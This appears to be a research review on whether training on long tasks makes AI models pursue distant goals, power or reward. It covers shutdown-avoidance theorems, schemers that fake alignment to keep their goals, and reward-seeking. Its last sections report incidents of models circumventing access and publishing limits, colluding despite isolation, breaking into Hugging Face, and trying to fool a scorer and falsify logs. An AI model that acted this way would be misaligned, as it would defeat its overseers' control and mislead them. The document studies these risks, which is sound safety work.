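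The new states never came up in training, so a goal that fits training still fits it after their rewards are swapped. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit again and again produces a goal that favours staying on. If there are n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% if n is 9.

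The discount factor, γ, determines which states count towards n. For a state to count, the agent's visits to it must add up to more than 1, with later visits weighted less. If the agent can reach a state on the tenth step and then stay there, γ must be above about 0.82, and if reaching the state takes 100 steps, γ must be above about 0.97. So a more patient agent avoids shutdown under a larger share of goals. The agent in this model also receives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas Turner and colleagues' agent keeps receiving it, so patience favors avoiding shutdown even more directly here.

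Both results take γ, which describes how much the agent cares about the future, as given, so neither shows that training makes an agent patient. The assumption that the agent learns a goal at all is also open to doubt. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, and calls it an open question whether frontier models internally represent shutdown as a cost.

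### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become one, because it would take too much time and probably fail. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* to separate the claim that power would be valuable to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue. Only the claim about pursuit predicts what an agent will do. The same distinction applies to the worked example, where doubled output is always useful but often not worth ten steps and a 30% risk. Gallow also describes an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and for whom gathering resources would only cause delay.

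Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would find power so easy to acquire that the downsides of acquiring it would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so the reply depends on knowing the agent's desires, and the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

To test the thesis, Gallow considers an agent with randomly chosen desires. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to favour either, even if one ends its existence. Across a wider range of choices, it leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology, and concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. One critic objected that Gallow's models contain no actions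 resembling the ones on Bostrom's list, so they can't show that agents would not favour those actions. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* also disputes the bias towards keeping desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds somewhat more truth in the thesis. Tarsney treats power as the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and its preferences are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Tarsney compares two options, A and B, under four definitions of power.

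| Definition | A gives more power than B if | How often a random agent picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery B does, and others | More than half the time |
| Interiority | A offers all of B's lotteries, with room to adjust each in every direction | Always |
| Permuted inclusion | The inclusion condition holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | The interiority condition holds after relabelling the outcomes | More than half the time |

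Survival roughly fits the inclusion definition. An agent that survives can get about the same result as being destroyed by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Money or computing power that helps with any goal comes closer to interiority, and an agent will accept at least a small loss or risk to gain that kind of power.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank them all and still predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. If the agent wants to avoid a single outcome and likes the rest equally, A is better because it guarantees a good result, while B gives only an 11 in 12 chance of one. But B is better for an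 agent that wants only one particular outcome, since it raises the chance of getting it from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4. So we can't say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

Near-absolute power avoids this problem because it serves almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power, and less predictive in a world of many competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

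Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes and don't discount, but time still matters because money widens an agent's choice of lotteries only if the agent can spend it before the last outcome it cares about. For example, if an agent's goal ends this afternoon, money it can't access until tomorrow doesn't give it any more options.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the theorems' reliance on counting states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. In the example with nine rooms, if Dreamland has 81 states and the agent can stay in any of them, an agent that cares only about the long run prefers Dreamland 90% of the time. If that result is right, developers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland. If it is wrong because a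 sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting states may mislead about shutdown too. The objection casts doubt on percentages such as n/(n + 1). It weakens the worked example much less, because that example is about what would serve a particular goal.

Thorstad also stresses that ordinary power-seeking falls far short of catastrophe. Most people want money but wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. To threaten humanity, an agent would have to want power so much that it was willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a country can seek power without wiping out all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people in them.

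A limited form of the premise still holds. A longer horizon gives an agent more reason to gather resources if it values distant outcomes, can use the resources to bring them about, and doesn't care enough about anything that would hold it back. The objections don't settle how many agents would meet these conditions or how much risk they would accept.

### Does skill at long tasks bring wanting with it?

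The arguments so far have assumed that agents have goals. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a 2023 post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that systems able to do long tasks will have them. Large projects keep running into unforeseen problems, and to finish one, a system has to notice each problem, work around it and return to pursuing the same goal. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which doesn't imply feelings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. He thinks it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for a system to succeed at long tasks without more wanting of this kind.

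Soares adds, with admittedly less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good food, warmth and friends, and they later invented birth control. A system that excels at removing obstacles might also treat an attempt to shut it down as another one.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system can be good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. It may answer just as well when asked about Y. A person or a simple program could ask the model such a question every hour and carry out the answers, completing a project that lasts months. If this counts as wanting, users can change what the system wants by changing the prompt. But Christiano said that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test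 what a system wants, and that Soares's definition is therefore too weak to support them.

Christiano thought that a system that gets high reward in many different settings is likely to want reward, or something that regularly comes with it. That tendency should grow with general competence and has no special link to long tasks.

One participant defended Soares by quoting his earlier comment that the world is too unpredictable for a complete plan, just as no chess program could list all its moves before the game begins, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. Others answered that a user can ask again after each surprise. One of them imagined a six-month project with process-based supervision, in which a person rates each hour of work. The model might then aim only for a good rating, but it could also do the job much worse than a model trained on final results.

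Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied that language models already want things to some degree when a prompt and supporting software set them a task. He considered it a separate question whether people can see and control those wants, and said the title of Soares's post claimed only a correlation with wanting, not with *hidden* wanting. Christiano answered that it would then be clearer to say that AI agents already pursue goals, and that this will become more dangerous as they grow more competent if their goals conflict with people's. Kokotajlo said he already put it almost exactly that way.

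Christiano's objection refutes the strong claim that ability at long tasks *requires* a model to have lasting goals of its own. The weaker claim that the two are correlated is still plausible, and developments since 2023 don't settle it. Prompted systems like those Christiano described can now do much longer tasks, but developers have also greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which one of Soares's critics had warned could make a system's aims harder to see and change.

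A distant goal can also come from outside the model. A program that prompts a model every hour for ways to increase a company's profit pursues profit for as long as it runs, even if the model's own goals extend no further than its next answer. A helpful model may recommend buying a competitor if that is the best answer. The user can change the program's goal, but can't change one that the model has learned and does not reveal. A later reviewer of Soares's post added that a system might aim both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and that integrity could take priority when the two conflict.

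### The goal horizon, not the time horizon

In the worked example, T is the number of future steps whose output the agent *values*, not the number it can carry out competently. If a model can complete a 1,000-step project but values only the output of the next 15 steps, it has no reason to spend 10 of them gathering resources. A model that values the output of all 1,000 steps does have a reason, though it may lack the skill to succeed. The premise therefore requires a long goal horizon, which METR's time horizon does not measure.

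While a longer horizon makes power more useful, greater ability makes it easier to get, which changes the other terms in the formula. A more capable model might gather the same resources in 2 steps instead of 10, which lowers the threshold from 20 steps to 4. Or it might cut the risk of being stopped from 30% to 5%, which lowers the threshold from 35 steps to about 21.

The two horizons can also grow together. A model that aims at the result of a month-long project has a goal horizon of at least a month, and may seek extra computing power or wider permissions in the meantime. But if it treats the project as several hundred separate jobs and aims only to finish each one, its goal horizon may never exceed an hour. The finished project would look the same either way, so to tell the two cases apart, developers need to know what the model is aiming at, which depends on what its training rewarded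 and how its goals carry over to new situations.

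## Which goals short and long training episodes would produce

A distant goal gives a model more reason to seek power, but developers cannot directly set how far ahead a model's goals reach. They choose how long episodes last and what to reward, and several different goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour. According to Carlsmith, a developer could end up with a model whose goals reach beyond the episode by training it on long episodes, or by using short episodes and rewarding whatever seems likely to have good results much later.

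### Month-long episodes

Carlsmith suspects that month-long episodes make beyond-episode goals more likely. His most concrete reason is that pursuing a goal over many years may take a large collection of rules of thumb, beliefs and patterns of attention, and a model that has worked on month-long projects already has many of these. It is used to thinking about delayed consequences and is better at predicting them. It may also think more about what happens after the month, which would give it more later outcomes to form goals about, though he calls this idea especially speculative.

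He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to drop the time limit altogether than one trained to care about five minutes. He can't justify this, and appealing to simplicity doesn't obviously help, because "five minutes" isn't clearly a simpler idea than "a month".

The argument from habits is weaker for a language model than for an agent trained from scratch. Pretraining text includes biographies, business plans and military histories, so a language model has been trained on a lot of long-range reasoning before its first episode. Long episodes would add practice in acting on that reasoning. The habits also make a distant goal easier to pursue without giving the model a reason to adopt one.

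Month-long episodes could cause problems even if the model has no goals that extend beyond them. A reward-seeker could get more reward by helping to take over the computers that assign it, if this raised its reward before the month ended. Its behavior would look increasingly like that of a *schemer*, a model that behaves well in training as a way to gain power later.

### Short episodes that reward distant results

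A developer who wants a model to maximise a company's profit over three years could have an expert read each hour of its work and reward whatever seems likely to raise that profit. The reward depends only on the expert's opinion at the time, but the developer hopes the model will come to pursue the three-year profit itself. Carlsmith compares this to deliberately causing *goal misgeneralisation*, a term that usually describes an accident in which a model competently pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

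The plan fails if the model learns to please the expert instead. Preventing that requires an expert who is hard to fool. An employee whose boss judges work accurately may get the best reviews by just doing the job, since thinking about the boss takes time away from the work. In the same way, a model that aims directly at long-term profit could score at least as well as one that aims at high ratings.

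The model may also learn a distant goal that isn't quite the intended one. The expert might see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but be unable to tell whether it will also harm many people outside the company. A reward given after three years could reflect any such harm. Carlsmith calls the expert's ratings "noisier" in this sense, and thinks they increase the risk of accidentally producing a schemer.

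Random errors would largely average out over a million ratings, so the main problem is whatever the experts consistently miss. Suppose none of them notices when a plan makes the company dependent on the model. A goal of raising profit and a goal of raising profit while gaining influence would then earn the same ratings, however many plans the experts read. Safeguards have the same problem, because a developer might rely on the model learning to value honesty and have no way to check whether it had.

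In this case, the time horizon of the model's goals depends on how far ahead the expert looks. An expert who rewards plans for the next decade directs the model's attention to the next decade, even if each episode lasts only an hour.

### A reward-seeker by default

Cotra and Carlsmith had raised the worry that inaccurate feedback will accidentally teach models to deceive people. In the *Appendices* to an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra expected an AI takeover eventually if developers kept training ever more powerful agents on diverse tasks with human feedback and automated rewards, even if they tested for bad behaviour and trained it away. In the June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah responded to the worry about deception by arguing that training would most likely produce a much less ambitious model.

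Shah's argument has four steps:

1. Developers could easily reward deception by accident.
2. They will do so in episodes that last a week or a month at most.
3. The natural lesson for the model is to take any opportunity to score well by the end of the episode.
4. Taking over the world makes sense only for goals that reach significantly further.

He concedes that a model that learns to deceive on short tasks might also deceive on long ones, and that he knows of no argument that rules this out. He therefore thinks ambitious misaligned goals are plausible enough to work on, but he doesn't expect them by default.

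The third step is the least secure because, as the gold-coin example showed, reward alone doesn't favour a goal that ends with the episode over one that extends beyond it. Shah has to assume that models tend to learn goals that extend about as far into the future as the rewards do.

The fourth step depends on how much a model can do in a week. If agents worked 20 to 40 times as fast as people, one agent could do about two to three years of full-time human work in that time. That is far too little for one agent to take over the world, but thousands of copies might do a lot of damage. A reward-seeker also wouldn't need to take over the world, because controlling the computer that records its score might be enough.

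*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the third step. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o3 increasingly did what it believed its grader rewarded, even when it believed that users or developers wanted the opposite. But the paper's measure doesn't distinguish seeking reward for its own sake from seeking it as a means to something else, so it can't show that the model's goals end with the episode.

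### Close relatives of the reward-seeker

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, so are several neighbouring motives. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm reinforces each action according to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return on an action is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ is the discount rate. A model could care only about the return on its current action. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and γ is 1, every action has the same return, so this model would usually behave like an ordinary reward-seeker. The difference matters for plots that take many steps, because at each step the model would care only about the return on that step's action.

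A model's goal could instead be to become the version the company deploys, even if that sometimes means giving up reward. Redwood calls such a model a deployment influence-seeker.

An *honest test* might distinguish some of these motives. The developer actually gives the model control of its own training on an isolated computer and checks whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

| What the model wants | How far ahead it looks | In an honest test |
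|---|---|---|
| A high return on the current action | The rewards that follow the action | Probably takes the reward |
| A high reward for the episode | The end of the episode | Takes the reward |
| To be the version in use | The end of deployment | Behaves well |
| Power for a later goal | Years or more | Behaves well |

The test works only if the model believes the offer. A reward-seeker that doubted the offer would expect the developer to interrupt and penalise it, so it would behave well too.

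How long a model thinks its episode is matters as much as how long it really is. If it expects a reward after building one piece of software, it has little time to do anything drastic, but if it regards its whole deployment as a single episode, taking over could be a feasible way to get a high reward. A single conversation can also contain more than one episode, as when a model receives a separate reward for checking its own work.

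Redwood Research gives a reason to expect these motives more often than scheming. A schemer seeks reward only as a means to a later goal, so it has to be ready to stop when reward no longer serves that goal. During training it never has to stop, so the reasoning about when to do so is never useful and may fade, leaving a simpler desire for reward.

A model that starts with short-term motives may not keep them. Developers will probably notice the most obvious reward-seekers and train against their behaviour, which favours models that hide their reward-seeking. A short-term motive also gives a model no reason to preserve that motive. If a model mostly wants reward now but also cares slightly about the distant future, only its concern for the future gives it a reason to influence what it will want later. The idea of reward may also stop making sense once a model controls the process that assigns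 it.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers how such a change might spread after training. One copy of a model might adopt an ambitious goal by chance, or because someone gave it a very ambitious task. It could then influence other copies through shared notes or memory. One such case might be enough. If it happened in one session in a million (an invented figure), a company that ran ten million sessions would see about ten cases. The author calls the analysis speculative, and also expects reward-seekers to be easier to control than schemers, partly because copies that each want their own reward have less reason to cooperate. For example, a reward-seeker asked to monitor another copy might readily report it.

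### From 100 days to 10,000

Shah's prediction would fail if motives learned on week-long tasks expanded to fit longer ones. Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano debated a similar question several years earlier, in the comments on Ngo's essay about the risks of narrow, non-agentic AI. Christiano had warned that AI systems might steer the world towards goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer *reported* crimes. Ngo answered that training on real tasks with slow feedback is very difficult, so developers will probably teach reasoning on tasks with quick feedback and let it transfer to longer tasks. He saw little reason for a system that understood the world in detail to favour easily measured goals on those longer tasks.

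Christiano thought a model trained on tasks of up to 100 days could handle a 10,000-day task in many ways. It could apply a short-term predictor repeatedly. It could deduce which actions are good over the longer period. It could extend whatever method had already taken it from planning days to planning weeks. Or it could spend today acquiring money and other flexible influence, and treat the rest as a 9,999-day task tomorrow.

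Taken literally, the last method would have the model gather resources every day for 9,900 days, because until then the remaining task is longer than any it trained on. It would do the kind of work it learned in training only in the last 100 days. This plan is sensible only if the resources keep their value and the goal is big enough to use them.

Christiano expected that training on steadily longer tasks would eliminate ways of reasoning that don't work on longer tasks and keep those that do. He thought many of the remaining ones would lead AI systems to pursue longer-term versions of their short-term goals, including goals that are easy to measure.

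Ngo objected that a longer task is often a different task. Increasing someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, while over a year it might mean doing original research. Training on the short task therefore hardly determines what the long version of the goal would be. Ngo expected the model to carry over a motive common to all its training tasks, most likely a general motive to follow instructions. Christiano replied that "do what the person giving instructions would rate highly" is equally natural to learn, and that a model with that motive would get more reward whenever the two motives conflicted.

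They also disagreed about when motives form. Ngo pointed out that the model sees the instructions but not necessarily the reward. Early in training it is bad at fooling people and may have no concept of reward, so its aims should form around what people want. Christiano thought models were already starting to respond to quirks of the rating process. The o3 results partly fit both views. The model's tendency to side with the grader was weaker early in the run, as Ngo would expect, but grew as training went on.

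Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about long-term checks. Training feedback has to take little time and labor, but thousands of researchers might spend years studying how a deployed system behaves. Ngo argued that few bad motives would lead a system to do well on both kinds of check. Christiano answered that wanting to look good to whoever is judging is one such motive. He argued that developers would keep trying training methods until systems passed the long-term checks, and that a system's behavior could look successful after a year without being good for people.

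Ngo is right only if the model gets into the habit of following instructions before it learns to exploit its raters, and later training mostly preserves that habit. Christiano's fear comes true only if ratings differ from what people really want often enough for the model to learn the difference, and the resulting motive extends smoothly to longer periods. Christiano was far from certain of this, and thought that if people really try, the chance of getting a good motive is at least 25% or 50% and at most 50% or 75%.

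### Goals that outgrow their training

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which Ngo later wrote with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, takes a more worried view of how goals extend. It gives the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. A more advanced model might similarly extend the goal of following instructions to ones that take much longer to carry out. In a similar way, some people grow up wanting the approval of those around them and end up seeking fame that lasts for generations.

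The paper suggests that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". By the same reasoning, a goal with no deadline may be simpler than a goal with one. This avoids Carlsmith's difficulty because the comparison is between having a time limit, whatever its length, and having none. But many training tasks have time limits, and a model that ignored them would do badly. It has to represent deadlines, though it could treat them as facts about each task rather than as limits on its goals.

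Users want models to follow instructions over longer periods. The harm comes if the model has learned the wrong goal. For example, it could learn to collect resources it doesn't need. In a small computer game that the paper describes, an agent got rewards for opening boxes, and each box required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When researchers provided more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

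Money and computing power could be like the keys. If acquiring them helps with most training tasks, a model may learn to want them for their own sake. Long tasks make this more likely, because resources have more time to be useful within the episode. A model with this goal might seek power without planning for the distant future, so long training could lead to power-seeking even if it doesn't produce long-term goals.

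The paper also describes a way for training to favour distant goals over near ones. Suppose training rewards action A, but the model's goal favours B. If the model considers only the next step, it chooses B, gets a low reward, and training changes its goal. If it looks beyond the end of training and understands its situation, it chooses A for now and gets a high reward. Its goal then stays the same, and it can choose B once people start to rely on it.

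This works only if the model has a distant goal and understands the training process before training has corrected the goal. Redwood's argument also suggests an opposite effect, because the reasoning that connects good behaviour to a later goal may fade if it never changes what the model does. Both effects could occur in the same training run, and neither argument gives a way to estimate their size.

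### Imitation first, consequences later

These arguments mostly concern reinforcement learning, but a language model is first trained to imitate text. In pretraining, the model's predictions never change the text, so it can't improve its score by making the rest of the page easier to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions affect the situations it faces next. If logging in to a server at the start makes later steps succeed, training reinforces logging in. Pretraining can still teach a model to write like an ambitious politician, but it doesn't reward the model for gaining power.

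In a very short task, an action earns reward mostly for its immediate result, while in a long one, much of its value lies in what it makes possible later. In May 2026, one writer used this difference to argue that today's models have a buffer against power-seeking, and that developers will probably wear it away. The writer expected this to depend on the share of computing power that goes to reinforcement learning, the length of the tasks, and how much general problem-solving they require.

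On this view, the buffer exists because pretraining shapes the network first and seems to teach it more strongly than reinforcement learning does. A helpful character also rarely lowers a model's score, since being decent doesn't make it much worse at mathematics. But systems that pursue outcomes are useful for making money and for building better AI, so the writer expects a developer that avoids long tasks to lose its lead to one that doesn't.

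Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gives a more detailed argument and some probabilities in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from pretraining alone at 5–10%, and by late 2025 he had lowered it to 1–5%. For reinforcement learning that accidentally brings out a harmful character from the pretraining data, his 2024 estimate was 10–15%. For training on long tasks that involve influencing the world, it was 20–25%, the highest of the three. His reasoning about long tasks runs as follows:

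1. Tasks such as running a company are valuable, and they directly reward gaining resources and influence.
2. Enough training on them produces agents that consistently pursue long-term goals.
3. Most such agents would pretend to share their developers' aims in order to keep their own goals.
4. Rewards for results then no longer change those goals, so the goals can be arbitrarily bad.

Hubinger thought in late 2025 that developers had hardly begun the first two steps. His example of a task that would select for power-seeking if developers trained on it was Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. The longer training tasks that developers described in 2026 mostly involved code, research papers and searches. In these tasks the developer usually supplies the computers and tools, so a model has less to gain from accumulating resources than a company manager would.

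One commenter accepted the first two steps but disputed the other two. The commenter argued that developers start with a model that has learned from people, rather than picking at random from all mathematically possible agents, most of which might fake good behaviour. Developers can then teach the model to accept correction before it becomes very capable, and can look for deception in its written reasoning and internal activity as well as judging its results. Hubinger replied that if a task rewards seeking power, any model that scores well on it will seek power, even if it started with a good character.

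His reply is right about behaviour during the task but less clearly right about motives, because an honest manager also raises money and hires people. Shah similarly said in the 80,000 Hours interview that well-meaning models will also pursue useful intermediate goals. The important question is whether the model stops when its instructions or its other values require it to, and a reward for profit alone doesn't teach it to stop. A commenter on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* raised the possibility that reinforcement learning on top of human imitation might produce systems that plan for results but have human-like goals.

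Short tasks are also less safe than the buffer argument implies. As the example of the administrator's password showed, gaining power can be useful within ten minutes. Training on enough tasks like that could gradually remove the buffer, even without a single long episode.

### Three training paths

A developer could train a model on short tasks only, on short tasks and then long ones, or on long tasks from the start. Few of these writers discussed all three paths, so parts of the table are inferences from their arguments.

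| View | Short only | Short, then long | Long from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Seeks reward within minutes or hours | Seeks reward within days or weeks | Seeks reward within days or weeks |
| Ngo, in the debate | Follows instructions on longer jobs too | Mostly keeps its early motives | Rarely finds a reward, so learns little |
| Christiano | May extend its short-term goals to any length | More likely to do so | Not covered |
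| The buffer argument | Mostly keeps the character it learned by imitation | Seeks power more as long training grows | Has little or no buffer |
| Byrnes | Friendly, but poor at building new fields of knowledge | Much the same while imitation supplies most of its ability | Ruthless by default |

**Training only on short tasks** creates the least direct pressure towards distant goals, but a model could still develop them. If experts reward an hour's work for its effects in ten years, Carlsmith's second case applies. The changes that Redwood describes could also happen after training, when copies of the model share notes on a project that lasts months.

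A curriculum trains a model on short tasks first and then on long ones, and this order may matter for goals as well as ability. Ngo argued that a model needs robust motives before it can learn from long tasks, because otherwise it would hardly ever reach a reward. Ngo also expected training on long tasks to be too limited to change those motives much. If a model can protect its goals by behaving well in training, the long phase might preserve whatever goals it starts with, good or bad. The last stage of short training would then be the most important one to get right. But Ngo recalled Christiano arguing in an earlier discussion that even a little further training can reshape motives. If so, the design of the long tasks matters more.

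**Long from the start.** An agent trained on month-long tasks from the start, without pretraining, would almost never succeed, so nobody is likely to train a leading model this way with current methods. But Byrnes expects later AI to get its abilities mainly from reinforcement learning and planning, and to keep learning as it works. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he agrees with researchers who predict such agents but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make them care about people.

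In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes said that the friendliness of current language models is no evidence about these later systems, because current models get most of their ability from imitation. Reinforcement learning and planning select for whatever leads to the desired result, and he expects them to produce ruthless agents unless someone finds a suitable reward. He thinks such a reward exists because human brains, in his view, use the same two methods, and people still often care about one another.

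Shah's argument implies that if a developer doubled the amount of reinforcement learning but kept every episode at one hour, the model would seek reward more determinedly but look no further ahead. The buffer argument implies that the model would also become more inclined to gain power on longer jobs, because imitation would have less influence on what it does.

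## Observed behaviour of models trained and run on longer tasks

These predictions are about a model's goals, but researchers mostly see only its behaviour. A model that works on one problem for two days may simply be persistent, or it may be aiming for a good score or for something that lasts beyond the task. Persistence is therefore weak evidence that a model is seeking a high score, and score-seeking is weak evidence that it has wider ambitions.

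### A model that kept trying

OpenAI designed the internal model that disproved the unit distance conjecture to work alone for very long periods. In July 2026 the company reported how the model behaved when staff used it for other work. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and it sometimes got around limits on what it was allowed to access or publish. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

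In one breach, staff had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Earlier models had given up on submitting when they met the restriction, but this one spent an hour finding a way past it. The models differed in persistence and capability, but not obviously in their goals. In another case, the model told the user that it was getting around a safeguard, which would be unexpected from a model with a secret plan.

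Sometimes each step looked acceptable and only the whole sequence showed where the work was heading. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious breach over the next several weeks. OpenAI didn't publish how often the model misbehaved per hour of work, so outsiders can't tell whether it became more likely to break rules as a run went on or just had more time to do so.

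The account fits Soares's expectation that systems able to do long tasks will treat limits as obstacles to work around. It doesn't show that long training episodes caused the behaviour, because the model differed from its predecessors in many other ways.

### Persistence learned from longer examples

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) varied the length of training examples directly, though they used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They collected records of a stronger model completing tasks by typing commands into a computer. They then trained copies of Qwen3-8B to imitate only the first part of each record, cut off at one of four lengths. Each copy attempted every task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark eight times.

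| Tokens imitated per record | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 10 hours | 78 | 24 |
| About 8,000 | 22 hours | 97 | 25 |
| About 12,000 | 35 hours | 111 | 29 |
| About 16,000 | 51 hours | 110 | 26 |

The copy trained on the shortest examples tended to stop too early. With 12,000 tokens, the number of runs that succeeded after recovering from an error rose from 61 to 82. Increasing the length to 16,000 tokens added almost no successes, but successful runs averaged 12.7 rounds of commands instead of 10.8. The researchers interpret this as the model continuing longer than necessary. They suggest that the late parts of long records vary so much that the training data contains too few examples of any one situation. When they trained a copy first on short excerpts, and then only on the continuations to which it already assigned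 the highest probability, successes rose to 126.

The length of the training examples can affect how readily a model gives up, even when the starting model and the set of records stay the same. But the longer excerpts also contained more text, so the copies differed in how much training they received. The experiment didn't test whether the more persistent copies were also more willing to break rules or gather resources.

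### Forgotten instructions

Some misconduct in long runs may come from poor memory. When OpenAI trained the long-running model to remember its instructions better, the model stayed aligned for longer. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of failure in agents doing harmless work for ordinary users. The agents sometimes broke a safety rule the user had stated many turns earlier, and GPT-5.5 did so at a rate of 11.5%.

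Shen and colleagues also analysed what happens as a run continues. Let hₜ be the chance that an agent breaks a rule at step t, given that it hasn't done so before. The chance of completing n steps without a violation is then

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

They prove that a violation is almost certain eventually if these chances stay above a series of numbers whose sum is infinite. Small constant chances compound, like errors in a chain of steps. At 0.1% per step, only 37% of runs get through 1,000 steps without a violation. Even a falling chance may not prevent one. If hₜ, the chance at step t, is 1/(t + 1), only one run in 1,001 gets through 1,000 steps without a violation. If it is 1/(t + 1)², about half of all runs never have one, however long they last.

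An agent can stay safe indefinitely only if its risk of breaking a rule at each step falls quite quickly during a run. Comparing models by their number of incidents is therefore misleading unless their runs are equally long. A model that works for 1,000 steps will break more rules than one that works for 10, even if both have the same aims and are equally careful at each step.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

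In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most detailed outside study of their motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents ran for several days.

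Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. The agents soon learned to work out the codes without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject a code obtained by cheating, so they looked for information about the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had. They attacked another company largely because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them.

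METR had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the reasons each one gave. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To see what they might find | 44 |
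| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Interest in the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and interest in solutions or other attempts for about 30. METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely and considers these two motives hard to tell apart. It did the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The exact counts are therefore doubtful, but classification error alone is unlikely to explain an interest in the scorer in 97 of 100 cases.

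Much of this looks like reward-seeking. The agents were trying to pass the evaluation, and they generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it." At least a fifth of the agents in METR's records showed interest in falsifying their own logs. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely reasoned about fooling people. A scheming model would probably have reasoned more about people, because they decide whether to keep using it.

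A reward-seeker that cares only about its own score doesn't fit this behaviour so well. Some agents set up experiments whose results would arrive only after their own runs had ended, so only other agents could benefit. Others provided information at the risk of failing their own task. One agent with a lot of computing budget left agreed to end its run early. It reasoned that its own chance of passing was probably close to zero already, so it had little to lose, but this doesn't explain why it cared about helping.

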